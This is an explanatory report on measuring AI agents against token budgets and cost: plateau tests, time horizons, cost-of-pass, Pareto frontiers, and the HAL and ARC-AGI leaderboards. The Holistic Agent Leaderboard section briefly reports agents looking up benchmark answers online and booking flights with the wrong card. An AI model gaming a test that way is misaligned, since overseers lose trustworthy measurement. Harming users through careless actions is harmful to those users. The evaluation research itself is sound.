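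The averages also hide large differences between models. The figure for FrontierMath is 11.7 ± 11.0 points, and it comes from only twelve tasks.

### When a curve counts as flat

To decide whether a curve had reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a curve as flat if its slope was below 1 point. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the score on a flat curve rises by less than about 0.3 points when the budget doubles.

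By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap, as were all ten on the hacking challenges and three of five on The Last Ones. All six levelled off on HealthBench within its usual budget. The other three benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. An older AISI study of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found no plateau. In the newer data for The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at a high one.

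The rule is stricter than the data can support. A model made 500 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro in each feedback condition, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, which is enough to change the classification from flat to rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5 points. McFadyen and colleagues present the threshold only as a descriptive convention. A report that uses it should also give the number of late successes.

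A curve can also be flat because attempts ended before using the full budget. Without feedback, the scaffold stopped 92% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and all of those on HealthBench because the model was repeating its answer. On TerminalBench, 34.5% ran out of tokens. The flat curves show that a larger budget didn't help these models in this scaffold, but a scaffold that pushed them to try new approaches might have produced a different result.

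### What the scoring rules add

The formula gives an attempt full credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Without feedback on the submissions, this resembles pass@k, where k is the number of submissions, and the user must likewise choose among them.

McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters by counting only the first or the last submission in the attempts without feedback. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, but this can only be true of the last submission, because scores on that benchmark rose by 12.7 points after the first submission. In a small pilot, using a model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

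Oracle feedback stops the attempt at the correct answer, so there is no need to choose among answers, but not every user can provide it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain beyond the usual budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. The table above shows only their average, 11.9 points. On FrontierMath the difference was small, with gains of 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it.

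The curve with oracle feedback suits people who can check answers as they go, including an attacker who can see whether a break-in succeeded. The curve without feedback, scored by the last submission, is the best guide for everyone else.

### What newer models gain from a larger budget

A higher curve can mean that a model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solves them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability. They counted a task as within reach if at least two separate attempts solved it, to exclude lucky successes. They measured efficiency and reliability only on tasks within a model's reach.

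The table shows the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on each benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty. It leaves out The Last Ones, which is a single task.

| Benchmark | Tasks within reach (points) | Output tokens per solved task | Success rate on tasks within reach (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |
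| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | No clear change |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. Efficiency improved on four. This comparison could be unfair to newer models, because they solve harder tasks that probably need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated it on only the tasks that every model could solve. They left out FrontierMath, which had just four such tasks. The overall pattern was the same.

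Progress on individual tasks was less even than these averages suggest. In its July post, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

A small token budget mainly hides a new model's ability to solve harder tasks than an older model can. These tasks often take the most tokens, so a tight cap can cut the new model off before it solves them.

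### Time horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

The effect of a larger token budget is easiest to see in time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to AISI, raising the budget for its hacking challenges from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

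Older models gained less from the larger budget, so the choice of budget affects how fast progress appears. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

The exact figures at 50 million tokens are uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published two months earlier, gives the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is probably an extrapolation. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. According to the same May post, success rates without the cap were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons at all. The July estimates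 use a statistical method that limits extreme values, which makes a calculation possible, but the suite still has too few long tasks.

AISI keeps the small cap for tracking progress because it leaves enough failures to measure and applies equally to every model. This is sensible for comparing models, as long as nobody takes the resulting horizon as the most a model can do. A horizon is also hard to interpret without its success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens. That figure is for a 50% success rate, so it is not comparable with AISI's 2 hours.

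Longer tasks need more tokens partly because they involve more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using extra compute to improve performance on the same task. It predicts that a model's costs will rise in proportion to task length at first, as a human's do, and then much faster as tasks approach the limit of the model's ability.

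A benchmark's curve of score against token budget combines two effects. A larger budget gives the model time to finish longer tasks, and it may also improve results on tasks the model already had time to finish. If a benchmark has tasks that need 1, 10 and 100 million tokens of routine work, its score will rise steadily with the budget even if the second effect is absent. An evaluator can separate the effects by plotting a curve for each task or by grouping tasks by length.

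### One long attempt or several shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their data to compare serial and parallel use of a token budget. They took each benchmark's token cap as the total budget and compared one attempt that could use all of it with ten attempts limited to a tenth each. They counted a task as solved by the ten attempts if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts pull ahead |
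|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

On the first three benchmarks, an agent builds up work over many steps, so splitting the budget across several attempts helps only when each attempt still has enough to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

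The large gains on the other two are harder to interpret. Almost all unsuccessful attempts on those two ended before reaching the cap because the model was repeating itself. Ten such attempts use roughly ten times as many tokens as one, even though the total allowed is the same. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from using more tokens rather than from dividing them better.

The model that graded HealthBench also differed by more than 0.2, on a scale where 1 is full marks, from the consensus of two stronger judges on about a third of the answers checked. The pass mark for this comparison was 0.38. A score that takes the best of ten attempts favours those the grader overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel, since they were too high about as often as too low, but that is true of an average, not of a best-of-ten score. This problem hardly affects Humanity's Last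 Exam, where the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. If an agent stopped early, they restarted it from where it had left off so that the tokens would be spent. An automatic judge scored every submission, so the agents always had feedback on how well they were doing.

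They compared solutions using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The ratings give a natural standard for repeated attempts. If one person makes n independent attempts and another makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are n to m that the first person has it. Making ten times as many attempts therefore gains 400 points on any task.

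At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing a session was better than starting a new one until their gains fell below 400. The agent Kimi Code reached that point at 38 million tokens on a packing problem, so Liu and colleagues predicted that a budget of 100 million tokens would work best split into three sessions. Three sessions did beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons.

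This result comes from one agent on one problem, though the same rule also beat both extremes on a machine-learning benchmark. The result relies on a judge that can pick the best of the three solutions.

### Running the test

An evaluator first chooses the range of budgets. It should start low enough to include the budget others have used, so that readers can compare results. The upper end depends on the claim. For a claim about a product, it should be the amount of compute a customer would pay for. For a claim about the most a model can do, it should be past the point where the score stops rising, if the evaluator can afford that. The budgets tested should be a constant factor apart, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens, because on many benchmarks each doubling adds a similar amount to the score.

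Human completion times help to set the upper end of the budget range. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures fit poorly with the exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 that AISI reports for the relationship. If the exponent describes how tokens grow with human time, an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The guide is therefore better suited to choosing a starting budget for a pilot than to setting the final cap. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

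Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on the March study, suggests looking at how the cost per success changes with the budget. The cost is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then falls, and rises again once most of the money goes to attempts that are stuck. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good choice for someone who wants cheap successes, but it can be too low for finding the limit of a model's ability, because AISI found that about 8% of its tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens.

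The budget also needs a unit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses a weighted count, in which an output token counts twice as much as a fresh input token, and a cached input token counts a tenth as much as a fresh one. The 50-turn bug fix would use about 395,000 weighted tokens instead of 2.6 million unweighted ones, so the study's cap of 5 million weighted tokens allows far more work than a cap of 5 million unweighted tokens.

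Another choice is whether to tell the model its budget. METR recommends telling it both the budget and the scoring rule, since a person would plan a day's work differently from a week's. METR does not know how much difference telling the model makes in practice. *Agent in a Bottle* lets the agent check its remaining tokens and time at any point. A model may still plan badly with this information. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this by stopping an agent partway through a task and asking how many more tokens it will need, or whether it can no longer finish within the budget.

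Whether the agent knows its budget affects how the evaluator can draw the curve. Reading all the points from one set of long attempts, as McFadyen and colleagues did, takes no more compute than measuring the highest point alone. But METR points out that this gives the same result as separate runs only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may use the first 5 million to explore, and cutting the record there would understate what it could do with a budget of 5 million. The evaluator therefore needs separate runs for each point if the agent knows its budget.

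Separate runs can also show that a larger budget lowers the score, which a curve of best scores cannot. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents short, medium and long budgets for a task that involved estimating galaxy redshifts. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. With no extra information about the task, the mean score fell from −0.43 with the short budget to −0.71 with the long one, probably because the agents pursued a wrong approach further. With a description of the interface, the mean score rose from −0.61 to −0.38.

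When separate runs at every budget would take too much compute, a reasonable compromise is to truncate long attempts for most of the curve and make separate runs at one small budget as a check. Truncating also requires scoring unfinished work, which may add a lot of compute if each scoring takes hours.

The report should give both the cap and the amount that attempts used, since the two can differ widely. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to train a small model, Joel Becker notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that some agents stopped after two to four hours on average. A reader who saw only the limit would think they had needed all ten hours. The report should also state why attempts ended, which submissions earned credit, what feedback the model received, and how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget, so that readers can tell whether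 the final score is only a lower bound.

### Forecasting the expensive part of the curve

If evaluators could predict scores at large budgets from runs at small ones, they would not need to do the large runs. AISI is working on methods for this but still lists it as an open question.

The simplest way to predict a score at a larger budget is to extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A model that scores 20% with 1 million tokens and 32% with 10 million would be predicted to score 44% with 100 million. This method fits AISI's hacking results, where each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount. It would have failed on benchmarks where the score levelled off, and nothing in the early part of a curve reliably shows where that will happen. In the work by Liu and colleagues, the curve for a whole group of problems did not predict the 38-million-token turning point on the packing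 problem. An older model's curve is also unreliable for predicting a newer model's scores, since newer models often keep improving at larger budgets.

Forecasting is easier for independent attempts, where Iyengar's predictions for thousands of attempts were off by only two or three points on average. Those predictions depend on every attempt having the same chance of success. A single long attempt lacks this regularity because one early mistake or discovery can affect everything after it.

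In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can forecast progress, mostly in model training. Given the first fifth of a smooth training curve, the best language model had a skill of 0.66, on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming the last value will persist and 1 is a perfect forecast. But when forecasting the progress of a single research agent, the models did no better than assuming its score would not change.

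The forecasts were more useful when they drew on several agents' runs on each task. The predicted ranking of tasks by remaining improvement then had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking. An evaluator could therefore run every task on a small budget and continue only the ones that look most likely to improve. As METR notes, the resulting score would belong to a different curve, because the budget would vary by task instead of being equal for all.

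## Comparing agents by accuracy and cost

A score-budget curve shows what one agent gains from more spending. To choose among several agents, a buyer can plot each one as a point on a chart, with average cost per task on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Suppose four agents have attempted the same tasks:

| Agent | Cost per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 40% |
| B | $0.50 | 55% |
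| C | $2.00 | 56% |
| D | $1.00 | 50% |

### Reading the chart

Agent B is cheaper and more accurate than D, so there is no reason to buy D. No agent is both cheaper and more accurate than A, B or C, so these three form the cost-accuracy frontier, also called the Pareto frontier.

The best choice among the three agents depends on what a solved task is worth. Moving from A to B costs $0.40 more per task and gains 15 points, which pays off if a solved task is worth at least $2.67 more than a failed one ($0.40 / 0.15). Moving from B to C quadruples the cost, adding $1.50 per task, and gains one point, so a solved task would have to be worth at least $150 more than a failed one. C's place on the frontier may also be luck, since identical runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by more than two points.

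A buyer with $0.30 per task can't afford to use B for every task, but can get higher accuracy than A alone by mixing the two. Sending each task to A or B by coin flip costs $0.30 on average and gives an expected accuracy of 47.5%. Changing the share of tasks sent to B can reach any point on the straight line between the two agents, so researchers usually draw the frontier as straight lines joining its members. An agent below those lines is a poor choice even if no single agent is both cheaper and more accurate. For example, an agent that costs $0.40 and scores 45% is cheaper than B and more accurate than A, but sending a quarter of the tasks to A and the rest to B also costs $0.40 and scores about 51%.

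Mixing works on average over many tasks. It does little for someone with one important task, which will go to either A or B.

A buyer who can check answers can do better than a random mix by trying A on every task and B only on the tasks A fails. This costs $0.10 + 0.6 × $0.50 = $0.40 per task and solves at least 55% of tasks, the share B solves alone for $0.50. If the two agents' successes were independent, it would solve 73%. The best system a buyer can build from several agents may therefore be well above the frontier of the individual agents.

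### The price of one success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and accuracy in one number. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, the cost-of-pass is

cost-of-pass = C / R

An agent that succeeds with probability R on each independent attempt needs 1/R attempts on average to get its first success, so its expected cost per correct answer is its cost per attempt divided by its accuracy. This is $0.25 for A, $0.91 for B, $3.57 for C and $2.00 for D. A is the cheapest, and D costs less per correct answer than C, even though C is on the frontier and D is not.

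These are fair prices only if somebody can recognise a failure and if each retry has a fresh, equal chance of success. Recognising failures is rarely free. Erol and colleagues leave checking costs out of their results but note that users can add them to the cost of an attempt. The table shows what happens to the four agents when each attempt also needs a check:

| Agent | Free checks | $1 per check | $5 per check |
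|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.25 | $2.75 | $12.75 |
| B | $0.91 | $2.73 | $10.00 |
| C | $3.57 | $5.36 | $12.50 |
| D | $2.00 | $4.00 | $12.00 |

Agent A no longer has the lowest total cost once a check costs about 97 cents, and at $5 a check it has the highest of the four. A few minutes of a professional's time would cost more than that, so when people have to review the work, the agent that is cheapest to run often costs more overall.

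In an appendix, Erol and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer multiple-choice questions with a single random letter. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, this gave a cost-of-pass of $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best model that wasn't guessing. Random guesses are useless to anyone who doesn't already know the answers. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding such systems, charging for failures, or requiring several successes in a row.

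The other condition, that every retry has the same chance of success, fails when tasks differ in difficulty. Erol and colleagues therefore define cost-of-pass separately for each problem, and it is infinite for a problem the model never solves. Suppose A's 40% comes from a 70% success rate on half the tasks and 10% on the rest. A success then costs $0.14 on an easy task and $1.00 on a hard one, so a buyer who retries until every task is solved pays an average of $0.57 per task. The original $0.25 is still correct as the total bill divided by the number of successes after one attempt at each task.

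The researchers assume that a human expert solves any problem the model can't solve for less, which keeps the average costs finite. By this measure, the best model depends heavily on the task. For two-digit addition, a correct answer from Llama-3.1-8B costs about 1/400 as much as one from o1. For AIME problems, the average cost is $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and the expert, but $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini and the expert. Most of the $15.33 must be the expert's fee, because the small Llama model costs almost nothing to run.

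Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting over three or four attempts brought no economic gain on any of their six datasets. This follows from the definition of cost-of-pass. Any method that picks one answer from k independent attempts has an accuracy of at most 1 − (1 − R)^k, which is never more than kR. The attempts cost kC, so the cost per success is at least kC / (kR) = C / R, the cost without voting. But cost-of-pass assumes that users can tell whether an answer is right, and voting is meant for users who can't. For those users, a vote over three of B's answers would cost an extra $1 per task. If it raised accuracy by five points, it would be worthwhile whenever a success was worth more than $20.

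Two other techniques did lower the cost in these tests. Self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, cut the cost by 24.9% on GPQA-Diamond but did not reduce it on four of the six datasets. TALE-EP, which has the model estimate how many tokens a question needs and work within that budget, cut the cost on all six, by 0.2% to 66.6%.

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

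*AI Agents That Matter*, first released in July 2024, established cost-accuracy comparisons for agents. At the time, developers of several agent designs claimed record accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The study's researchers reran three of these designs: LDB, which debugs its program by following the execution step by step; LATS, which searches through alternative solutions; and Reflexion, which has the model analyze why a program failed before writing another.

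They compared these with three baselines that only check a program against the example tests in the problem statement and try again if it fails:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times at temperature zero.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature to 0.3 and then 0.5.
- Escalation starts with the small model Llama-3 8B and moves through GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B to GPT-4.

The final grade came from a separate set of tests. The table gives averages over five runs, with the cost of all 164 problems at April 2024 prices:

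| System | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming scored within a fraction of one problem of the best elaborate agent and cost well under half as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower than GPT-4 alone, though its scores ranged from 82.3% to 91.5% across five runs. None of the papers that introduced these agents reported cost as a main result, and the researchers knew of none that had compared its agent with baselines like these.

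GPT-4 alone costs $1.93 and falls below the mixing line. Using the escalation strategy for about a quarter of the problems and the warming strategy for the rest would cost the same and score higher, at about 91.2%.

Escalation scored lower than GPT-4 alone because the example tests were an imperfect verifier. The cheaper models sometimes wrote a program that passed them but failed the final tests, so the problem never reached GPT-4. With older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were less likely to have been trained on HumanEval, escalation scored 87.6%, slightly above GPT-4 alone at 86.5%, for a seventh of the cost. The main result also held with these older versions, as warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, LDB 91.2% for $9.31 and LATS 83.5% for $360.

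The evidence comes from one easy benchmark with example tests for every problem, where retrying is unusually effective. The first version of the paper said there was a lack of evidence that planning, reflection and debugging had caused the reported gains. The published version of May 2025 says only that the source of the gains is unclear. It adds that the reasoning model o1 outperformed GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even at equal inference compute. Reasoning can therefore be worth its cost, but a new agent's gains can be attributed to its design only if it beats plain retries at the same cost.

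The same study also tried to lower costs by design. DSPy, a framework for building systems around language models, can improve a prompt by adding up to eight worked examples, and every call then has to pay for those extra tokens. The researchers instead searched for the combination of temperature, examples and formatting instructions that gave high accuracy with few tokens. They tested the results on 200 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and measured how often the agent retrieved all the right articles:

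| Design | GPT-3.5: accuracy, cost per 100 questions | Llama-3-70B: accuracy, cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting instructions only | 37.7%, $0.07 | 52.7%, $0.11 |
| Standard DSPy examples | 47.0%, $0.38 | 62.2%, $0.66 |
| Joint optimisation | 50.9%, $0.17 | 60.1%, $0.37 |

Joint optimisation cut the running cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B, with similar accuracy. The search cost $2.71 and $3.84 respectively, a one-time expense that the savings would cover after about 1,350 questions. But the choice of model mattered more. Llama-3-70B with only formatting instructions was cheaper and slightly more accurate than the fully optimised GPT-3.5 agent, so a developer who tuned only GPT-3.5 would have missed the better option.

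### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) extended this approach from one benchmark to nine. They tested agents built on nine models on tasks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. Their software, HAL, records the tokens and cost of every run in the same way, whichever company provides the model.

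The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, and its extra accuracy rarely justified the higher price. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on the frontier most often, in seven of the nine benchmarks.

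This result is less favorable to Gemini 2.0 Flash than it sounds. Kapoor and colleagues start the frontier at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a buyer can always choose to use no agent. The first agent on such a frontier is always the one with the lowest cost divided by accuracy, as A is among the four agents above. A very cheap model can be that first agent even if it fails most of its tasks.

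The token and dollar frontiers did not always include the same models. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, but on the dollar frontier in only one, because it used relatively few tokens but each one was expensive. A price cut could put it on more dollar frontiers without any change to the model. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had already fallen by 80% since its release.

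The researchers also compared lower and higher reasoning effort for the same model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. If effort had no effect and there were no ties, lower effort would still win at least 21 of the 36 comparisons about 20% of the time. The high setting for the Anthropic models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is few for a long task. The safest reading is that a small increase in reasoning did not reliably make these agents more accurate, and a buyer should test the higher setting before paying for it.

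Two agents on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, had nearly the same accuracy but very different costs. Running the benchmark cost $171 using GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct, and $1,577 using Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold, which scored about two points lower. Kapoor and colleagues use this comparison to show how much a scaffold affects cost. But the agents also use different models at different prices, so the scaffold accounts for only part of the ninefold difference. Which scaffold works better also depends on the model, since Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct.

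Specialised scaffolds were usually more accurate but more expensive. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a scaffold made for programming was more accurate than a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, a specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

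A chart of accuracy and running cost doesn't show how much harm an agent's failures would cause. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the run logs and found agents doing things that would be disastrous in practice, such as booking flights with the wrong card. They also found eight cases where an agent had looked up the benchmark's answers online. HAL doesn't report how long agents take, because running hundreds of them at once causes delays that an ordinary user would not experience.

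Princeton University's *HAL* website now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. The newest model among its top performers is Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, so the leaderboard does little to help readers choose among current models. Its comparisons of accuracy and cost are still useful. On SciCode, which asks agents to program scientific algorithms, o3 with a tool-using scaffold ($111.11) and o4-mini with a single prompt ($1.74) both scored 9.2%.

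The site also shows how quickly a frontier can move. A frontier includes only agents that somebody has tested, and a better scaffold can make all of them look overpriced. On CORE-Bench Hard, the only benchmark where Opus 4.1 had been on the dollar frontier, it scored 51.1% for $412 in the benchmark's own scaffold. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, later scored 77.8% for $87, and 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand. The team has declared the benchmark solved.

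### How ARC-AGI came to report cost

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks made of visual puzzles that people can solve without special training. In December 2024, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% within the leaderboard's compute limits and 88% without them. Without the limits, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

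ARC Prize first estimated that the better result cost around $3,000 per puzzle. It later raised the estimate to as much as $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the product was a different model and that customers could not buy the preview's level of compute.

By then, ARC Prize was listing a cost per task next to its scores. The released models did much worse on ARC-AGI-1 than the preview, and all of them scored below 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2:

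| Model and effort | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | $0.05 | 1.6% | 21% |
| o4-mini, medium | $0.23 | 2.3% | 42% |
| o3, low | $1.22 | 1.9% | 41% |
| o3, medium | $2.52 | 2.9% | 53% |

On both benchmarks, o4-mini at medium effort scored slightly higher than o3 at low effort, and on ARC-AGI-2 it cost less than a fifth as much. The ARC-AGI-2 scores differ by less than two puzzles out of 120, so only the difference in cost is clear.

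At high effort, both models often ran out of time or returned nothing. o3 answered only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off the leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first were also the easier ones. If the missing answers counted as failures, o3 would score about 30%, below its score at low effort. A developer who reported accuracy and cost only for completed runs could make a failed configuration look like a record.

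ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots score against cost per task and connects each model's points across effort levels, so readers can see each model's curve alongside the frontier. The chart also includes entries from ARC Prize's annual competition, which must run within strict compute limits. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the next competition and the winner reached 91.25%.

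ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games that have no instructions. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing a long task, as EconoTimes (2026) reports. The standard run cost $26,098 and a run with OpenAI's tools cost $18,817, according to R&D World.

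The run with OpenAI's tools was 28% cheaper than the run with the standard scaffold. The standard scaffold passes on only the notes that the model chooses to keep. OpenAI's tools preserve the model's earlier reasoning and compress long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and improved its efficiency. ARC Prize shows results for both setups. The standard scaffold is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while OpenAI's tools are closer to what a customer would use.

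ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark also measures how many actions a model needs compared with people, since an agent could otherwise finish a game by trying everything. Astra's computing was expensive, but it learned the games in relatively few actions. In a run at maximum effort with OpenAI's tools, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, according to R&D World.

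By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On ARC-AGI-1, those three and two other Gemini 4 models all scored 98.5%. Accuracy no longer separates the leading models on these two benchmarks, so cost is one of the few useful comparisons left.

### Whether researchers should ignore price

Some researchers object that a measurement of ability shouldn't include price. A model doesn't become more capable when its developer offers a discount, and a result shouldn't change because one company can buy chips more cheaply than its rivals. The first o3 result, for example, showed that a language model could solve most of ARC-AGI-1, which was important to know even though each puzzle cost thousands of dollars.

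*AI Agents That Matter* largely accepts this argument about dollars. It distinguishes researchers, who want to know what made a model better, from developers choosing a model for a product. Prices fall over time and differ between providers, so they are a poor basis for a lasting scientific comparison. But developers need to know about those changes and differences, and substitutes for price can mislead them. When Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, it compared models by the number of parameters they use for each token. On that measure, the related Mixtral 8x7B looked about as expensive as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B.

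The argument does not justify ignoring how much compute a system used, because retries alone could account for the HumanEval gains. *AI Agents That Matter* concludes that agent evaluations should control for cost even when the expense itself doesn't matter. For research, matching budgets in tokens or operations is usually better than matching them in dollars. Showing that a system can do a task at all requires no budget limit, but readers still need to know whether it took one attempt or 1,024.

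A benchmark built for research can also mislead buyers about cost. NovelQA tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels, and it submits all the questions about a book at once, so a model given the entire novel processes it only once. Retrieving a few relevant passages for each question was about equally accurate and cost half as much on the benchmark. But readers usually ask one question at a time. Retrieval then cost less than a twentieth as much as giving the model the whole novel, which had to be processed again for each question. Discounts for cached text would narrow that gap today, but buyers should still measure cost for the way they expect to use the model.

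*AI Agents That Matter* comes with a small web tool that lets readers enter current token prices and redraws the comparison. Old results that include token counts can therefore still help someone choose an agent today.

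## Separating progress in models from growth in spending

On several benchmarks, the record score and the cost of setting it have risen together. A new record may come from a better model, a larger budget or both, and readers can't tell from the published scores alone how much each contributed.

Suppose two agents try to speed up a program, and the score is the percentage of running time they save. With x dollars to spend, the older agent scores 0.2√x and the newer one 0.4√x. The developer tested the older agent with $100 and the newer one with $400, so the published scores are 2 and 8. The full results would be:

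| | $100 | $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 2 | 4 |
| Newer agent | 4 | 8 |

The better agent accounts for 2 points of the 6-point gain if the two agents are compared at the $100 budget, and 4 points if they are compared at $400. Extra spending accounts for the rest. Both answers are correct, and they differ because the newer agent improves more with the extra money. Any claim that a certain share of progress came from spending relies on one of these comparisons, often because nobody ran the older agent with the larger budget.

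### Ways to compare two generations

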